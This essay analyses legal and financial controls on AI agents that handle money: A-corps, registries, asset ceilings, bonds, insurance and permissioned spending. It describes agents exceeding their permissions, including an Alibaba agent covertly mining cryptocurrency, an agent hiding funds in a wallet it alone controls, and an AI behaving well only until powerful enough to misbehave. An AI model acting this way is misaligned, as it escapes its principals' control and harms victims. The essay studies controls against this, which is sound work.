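Unlike an AI agent, Wells Fargo is a legal person, so the Federal Reserve could give it orders and its customers could sue it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports the law firm Gamma Law's view that an AI wallet can't own property or bear liability under current US law, so courts must hold a user, developer or platform responsible. Some legal scholars want agents to run companies that own assets and can lose them, while several writers on payments think an agent needs only permission to spend someone else's money.

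### Companies run by agents

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A managing agent would have a cryptographic key that let it spend the company's money and settle its lawsuits. The managing agent could issue narrower credentials to other agents, such as one for purchases of up to $100. The law would treat anything an agent did with a valid credential as the company's act, so the company couldn't escape a debt by blaming a sub-agent.

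The argument builds on the instrumental convergence thesis and adds that some resources are essential, since an agent can't run without computing power. If an A-corp holds those resources and a court takes $5,000 from it to pay a victim, its agents have $5,000 less to pursue their goals. Capable agents will therefore take precautions even if they don't care about the law.

A fine has to reach the right agent, though. Punishing one copy of a model achieves little if another copy with the same goals keeps the money. Arbel and colleagues expect managers to solve this by sharing control only with agents they trust. If one agent is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another prefers Copenhagen, the first might let the second research car services to the airport, but not buy the tickets. A-corps whose managers choose badly will run out of money and close. The survivors should mostly contain agents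 with compatible goals, and so respond to a fine much as a single agent would.

Nobody has tested this prediction with a real A-corp. It also assumes that agents have some use for the company's money. An agent that only wants to finish today's job has little reason to care about a fine next year. The owner could also take all the assets as dividends. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might let successful agents spend some of the money on the agents' own goals, as a kind of salary, but many principals would rather their agents had no such goals.

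### What a registry and a court could see

A public registry would list each A-corp, its human owners and the keys its agents use. It could also list what each agent may do, such as commit the company to at most $10,000 in one market until a certain date. A seller could check a credential against the registry almost instantly, without learning the owner's name. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the credential to the company and its owner through the agents that had delegated authority.

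The registry would make it much easier to apply one ceiling to all of an owner's A-corps. Arbel and colleagues think the law will eventually have to require registration, because some buyers and sellers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with.

But the registry Arbel and colleagues describe doesn't include accounts. It could show that an agent is allowed to commit $10,000 even if the company has only $10. A court could demand the company's records after an accident, whereas a cap on holdings needs regular reports beforehand. Arbel and colleagues expect customers to avoid A-corps that couldn't cover the damages from a large contract, but a pedestrian hit by an agent's vehicle can't choose which A-corp to deal with.

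### Too little to lose

A low net-position cap conflicts with this scheme. If an agent may hold only $2,000 and causes $50,000 of damage, the victim can recover at most 4% of the loss from the agent.

The cap also gives the agent less reason to be careful. Suppose a shortcut saves the agent $300, leaving it with $2,000, but has a 10% chance of causing the $50,000 of damage. The expected damage is $5,000. The agent can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $200, and the shortcut pays. If courts always catch it, an agent that cares only about its money will avoid the shortcut when

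> p × min(H, A) > g

Here p is the chance of harm, H is the damage, A is what a court can take and g is the gain. The agent needs more than $3,000 at stake, or more than $6,000 if courts catch it only half the time.

The threat of losing even $2,000 might deter an agent that needs the money to pay for computing. But an agent with only $2,000 would lose the same amount whether it caused $5,000 of damage or $5 million, so the threat would give it no reason to prefer the smaller harm.

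If the owner takes everything above the ceiling, the owner gets the $300 and has a reason to tolerate shortcuts. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which an A-corp's owner would normally lose no more than the value of the company. The owner of the hypothetical vending agent could collect about $13,500 a year while leaving $2,000 to compensate anyone the agent harmed.

Courts can sometimes make owners pay personally, for instance when a company has too little capital. Arbel and colleagues want courts to do this readily for A-corps, but they cite a 1966 New York case, *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, that shows the limits. A taxi owner had split his business into ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The court ruled that the company's lack of money wasn't enough by itself to make him liable to a man hit by one of the cabs. An owner with ten thinly funded agents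 might be in a similar position. Arbel and colleagues don't say how much capital an A-corp should have.

### A minimum and a ceiling together

If the principal must pay for all the harm an agent does, the agent's small balance matters to a victim only when the principal can't pay. Arbel and colleagues object that some principals will be bankrupt, abroad or impossible to find. They also argue that making a principal pay for harm that nobody had a practical way to prevent doesn't deter it.

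The law may not make clear who should pay for an agent's mistake. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. The user authorised the spending and the airline supplied what the agent ordered. The loss could fall on the user, the AI provider, the airline or several others, and there is no rule yet for choosing among them. Wagman suggests settling this in advance, perhaps by assigning the loss to whoever could prevent the mistake most cheaply.

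Once it is clear who bears a loss, an insurer can price it. PYMNTS's *Businesses Move to Rein In AI in the Shift to Autonomous Finance* reports that the startup AIUC raised $15 million to insure losses from AI agents' failures. If an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $50,000 of damage, expected claims are $500 a year, so even an agent with a $2,000 ceiling might afford the premium. Full cover would remove the agent's financial reason to be careful, unless accidents raised its premium or it paid a deductible. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect the agent's records, which could help an owner enforce a cap.

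Another possibility is a bond, money that a third party holds to pay victims and that the agent can't spend. The table adds a $10,000 bond to the example, and the owner still caps the agent's other net assets at $2,000.

| Arrangement | Most the agent can spend from its own assets | Available to a victim with $50,000 of damage | Agent's expected loss from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 ceiling | $2,000 | $2,000 | $200 |
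| Ceiling and $10,000 bond | $2,000 | $12,000 | $1,200 |
| Ceiling, bond and $38,000 of insurance | $2,000 | $50,000 | $1,200 |

With the bond, the shortcut is no longer profitable. The required minimum and the ceiling can both apply because the minimum covers the bond and the ceiling covers the agent's other money. If the ceiling counted the bond too, the owner would have to raise it from $2,000 to $12,000 to make room for the $10,000 reserve. The agent must also be unable to borrow against the bond, or it could turn the reserve into spending money.

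The last column assumes that the agent treats the bond as its own. If the owner supplies the money, losing it may not deter the agent unless the agent has to stop work until someone refills the bond. An agent with a surplus of $400 a month would take 15 months to replace $6,000.

Arbel and colleagues mention a flexible ceiling, a licence that would let an A-corp grow as it built a record of trustworthy behaviour. But they also discuss the worry that an AI might behave well only until it was powerful enough to misbehave, and such an AI would earn the larger licence. They answer that an A-corp's wealth would be visible and could be confiscated, and that other A-corps would have reason to help stop a rogue one. That answer seems more convincing while the A-corp is still small, and a fixed ceiling would keep it small however well it behaved.

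### Permission to spend someone else's money

The opposite proposal is for agents to hold no balance. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that a company can keep its money in one place and authorize its software to make approved payments. The company would set each agent's limits, permitted payees and purposes. Cards, stablecoins or bank transfers would only carry out the payments.

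Safahi (2026), in *Capability Is Not Permission*, draws on a career in payments to make a similar case. A card can pay for anything, but each bank approval covers only a particular amount, merchant and moment. The bank can cancel the card, and the holder can't override its limits at the till. Safahi complains that people instead give agents instructions like "Buy what I need for the trip" without saying what the agent may not do.

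Axon Finance's *Your AI Agent Doesn't Need a Wallet* applies the idea to blockchains. The owner keeps the money in a vault and registers each agent's key with a spending limit. The agent signs payment requests but holds no money. Axon Finance, which promotes this design, contrasts it with giving each of 50 agents its own wallet, where a thief with one agent's key can take everything in that agent's wallet. With a vault, the thief can take only what the agent's limit allows, but a flaw in the vault could expose the money for all 50 agents.

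Under this arrangement, customers pay the principal. The agent that nets $30 a day in the Auto-Collect example would earn its principal $10,950 in a year and still have no balance and the same spending limit. Visa CLI comes close to this arrangement, since its agents spend from their owner's wallet. But if a principal raised the limit by a dollar for every dollar the agent brought in, the limit would amount to a net outlay cap, and the agent's business could grow indefinitely even though the agent owned nothing.

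According to the documentation for the blockchain Base, an agent without a wallet can't pay for services, receive payments or prove its identity. But a principal's account can handle the payments, and a registered key can identify the agent. Catena's *Beyond Automation* argues that agents need their own money. Its examples are an agent that can't pay a cloud bill at 2 a.m. and another that waits hours for approval to buy data. A company card with a standing limit would solve both problems.

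The permission model rules out a self-funding agent like Automaton. It also stops an agent from saving for a purchase above its limit or paying damages from its own assets, so victims would have to rely on the principal or an insurer for compensation. The agent could still stockpile computing credit, as it could with a company card.

### Money that nobody can freeze

Both proposals need someone who can stop or seize money. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that with cryptocurrency there is often no such person. A bank can refuse a payment, reverse some mistakes or freeze an account, but generally nobody can do these things on a blockchain, and an address doesn't reveal who controls it. Usually nobody can delete a smart contract either, which is a blockchain program that can hold and pay out money by itself.

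Suppose an owner tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and it launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The scheme could keep attracting victims after someone found the agent and switched it off. The agent could also use a smart contract to hire strangers, who wouldn't have to trust it because the contract would pay them automatically. Marino and Juels think it may be almost impossible to stop an agent from trading legally to buy computing power for a cyberattack.

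They cite several early incidents. An agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000, which a cap on each payment could have prevented. At Alibaba, an agent under development opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Mining earns coins for computing work, so an agent using someone else's computers can do it without spending anything, and a cap on spending would not limit that income.

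Marino and Juels call for research into limits on funding and spending, wallets that also need a human's signature, and ways to shut down smart contracts. Requiring a human's signature would stop the agent from spending its earnings on its own, but the agent could still receive money.

They acknowledge that some control remains. Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, and many exchanges check customers' identities before converting cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Arbel and colleagues add that an agent outside the A-corp system would struggle to buy computing power, because sellers would prefer a customer they could sue. That may be true of a large cloud contract, but a seller who has already been paid for an hour of server time has much less need to sue.

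A fine also deters less when a court can't seize the money to pay it. Suppose an A-corp has no bond and $12,000 of assets, but its managing agent has moved $10,000 of that to a wallet that only the agent controls. A court can then take only $2,000, so the $300 shortcut is profitable again. A bond would be harder to hide, because a third party would already hold the money before the agent did any harm.
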